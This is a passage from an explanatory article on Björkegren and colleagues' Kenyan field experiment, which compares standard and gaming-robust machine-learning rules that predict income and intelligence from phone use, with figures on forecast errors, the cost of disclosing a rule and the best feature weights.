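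The 11% probably overstates the benefit for a typical prediction. Björkegren and colleagues chose which characteristics to predict partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that this favours cases that are sensitive to gaming. However, the robust rules could have been better. A programming error distorted the spread of gaming ability until the last week, and the cost estimates turned out not to be the best fit to the data. According to the final model's forecasts, the median rule in use still achieved 90% of the improvement that a corrected rule would have.

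Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives separate results for intelligence, where the right payment was 1,000 shillings for people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for everyone else. The disclosed standard rule had an error of $5.04 and the robust rule $4.89. Ignoring the data and paying everyone 500 shillings would have had an error of exactly $5.00, slightly better than the standard rule and only slightly worse than the robust one, and would have given nobody a reason to game.

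The estimated costs can also be used to forecast how other approaches would have done. One is to fit a standard rule using only the half of the behaviours that are hardest to change. For income, this would reduce the forecast error of a disclosed rule from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, it would do no better than the standard rule, because it discards useful features. Another approach is to keep retraining, which in simulations came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up less accurate than no retraining.

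### A small part of the frontier

The field test compared only two kinds of rule, both designed only for accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues also calculated income rules for a decision-maker who puts some weight on the cost of gaming to participants, and they report those rules with their forecast errors. The last column below applies the quadratic cost formula to those rules for a person with a gaming ability of 1.

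| Income rule | Forecast error when disclosed | Gaming expenditure per week |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.831 | 4.3 cents |
| Robust, no weight on gaming costs | $3.586 | 0.50 cents |
| Robust, weight 0.1 | $3.586 | 0.49 cents |
| Robust, weight 0.5 | $3.598 | 0.13 cents |
| Robust, weight 1 | $3.607 | 0.06 cents |

All four robust rules dominate the standard one. Among them, raising the weight from 0 to 1 cuts gaming expenditure by almost 90% and raises the error by 0.6%. The earlier examples showed the same pattern near the commitment optimum, but here it arises partly because phone use is a weak predictor of income, which leaves little accuracy to lose. Nobody has tested the last three rules on real people.

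### What disclosure cost

Three comparisons are easy to confuse:

- Disclosing the standard rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%.
- Disclosing the robust rule raised its error from $3.71 to $4.13, or 11%.
- Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%.

The last figure is the relevant one for a lender that keeps its scoring rule secret and is considering publishing it. Björkegren and colleagues treat it as the cost of transparency once the decision-maker has adapted. Their model forecast 9.8% from the costs alone, so a lender could estimate this figure before publishing its rule.

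The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The 2023 version estimated the loss from disclosure at 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust one, and the loss from moving from secret to disclosed rules at under 8%. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported 23% for the standard rule, the same as the current version. The current estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points on the 23% and 4.2 on the 9.3%.

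A check in the online appendix leaves out participants who had earlier faced simple rules that paid for the same behaviours as their full rule, because those simple rules might have taught them how to respond. Under disclosure, the robust rule still has the smaller error, $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error when it is kept secret rises to $5.12, so disclosure now appears to make that rule more accurate. The $5.12 figure has a standard error of $0.45, so the reversal may be chance. The evidence that the robust rule is better when people can see it is stronger than any estimate of how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

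### Whether people found the best response

When the rule was secret, people knew only what the app was trying to guess. They still tried to game the rule, but often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Across all the full rules, 61% of the estimated changes under secrecy went against what the rule rewarded, and 21% went against it and were statistically significant. When people could see the rule, about three-quarters of the changes went in the rewarded direction, although only 17% were both in that direction and significant. The standard rule's error under secrecy was only 3% higher than on ungamed data.

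Even when people could see the formula, they did not respond quite as the model assumes. Their behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the rate of pay, as quadratic costs imply, but they seemed to react less to losing money than to earning it. This difference is tentative because few participants faced negative rates. If it is real, features that a rule penalises, such as texts in the income rule, can safely carry somewhat more weight than the model gives them.

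The forecasts also overestimated the error of the standard rules, at $7.78 against an actual $4.64. They were close for the robust rules, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. The model seems to overestimate gaming mainly where a rule rewards it heavily. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules prone to gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do this.

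In a cheaper experiment that supports this, the researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet a rule built on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's forecast improvement over the standard rule for income, though none of it for intelligence.

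Differences between people mattered more than the average response. When the researchers removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model in which nobody gamed.

A gameable feature should get more weight when people respond weakly to a rule, and less when their responses are uneven. In Frankel and Kartik's one-feature model, the best weight is 0.59 when gaming ability has a variance of 1. If everyone responds half as strongly as they should, the variance of the response falls to a quarter and the best weight rises to 0.77. If instead everyone has the same gaming ability, the best weight is 1, but when half of them ignore the rule, the variance of the response rises from zero to a quarter and the best weight falls to 0.77. With a single cut-off, people who don't respond at all also lower the best cut-off, as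 in the earlier example, where it fell from 0.7 to 0.6 when half the population never gamed.

In Kenya, the model overestimated how much gaming would damage the standard rules, which suggests that the best weights were a little higher than it implied. But participants usually faced a different rule each week and had little chance to learn from one another, since only 3% of their calls and texts were to other participants. Borrowers who face the same rule for years can practise and share tips, as romance authors did with Amazon's recommendations, so a lender that copied the weights from this experiment would probably find them too high.
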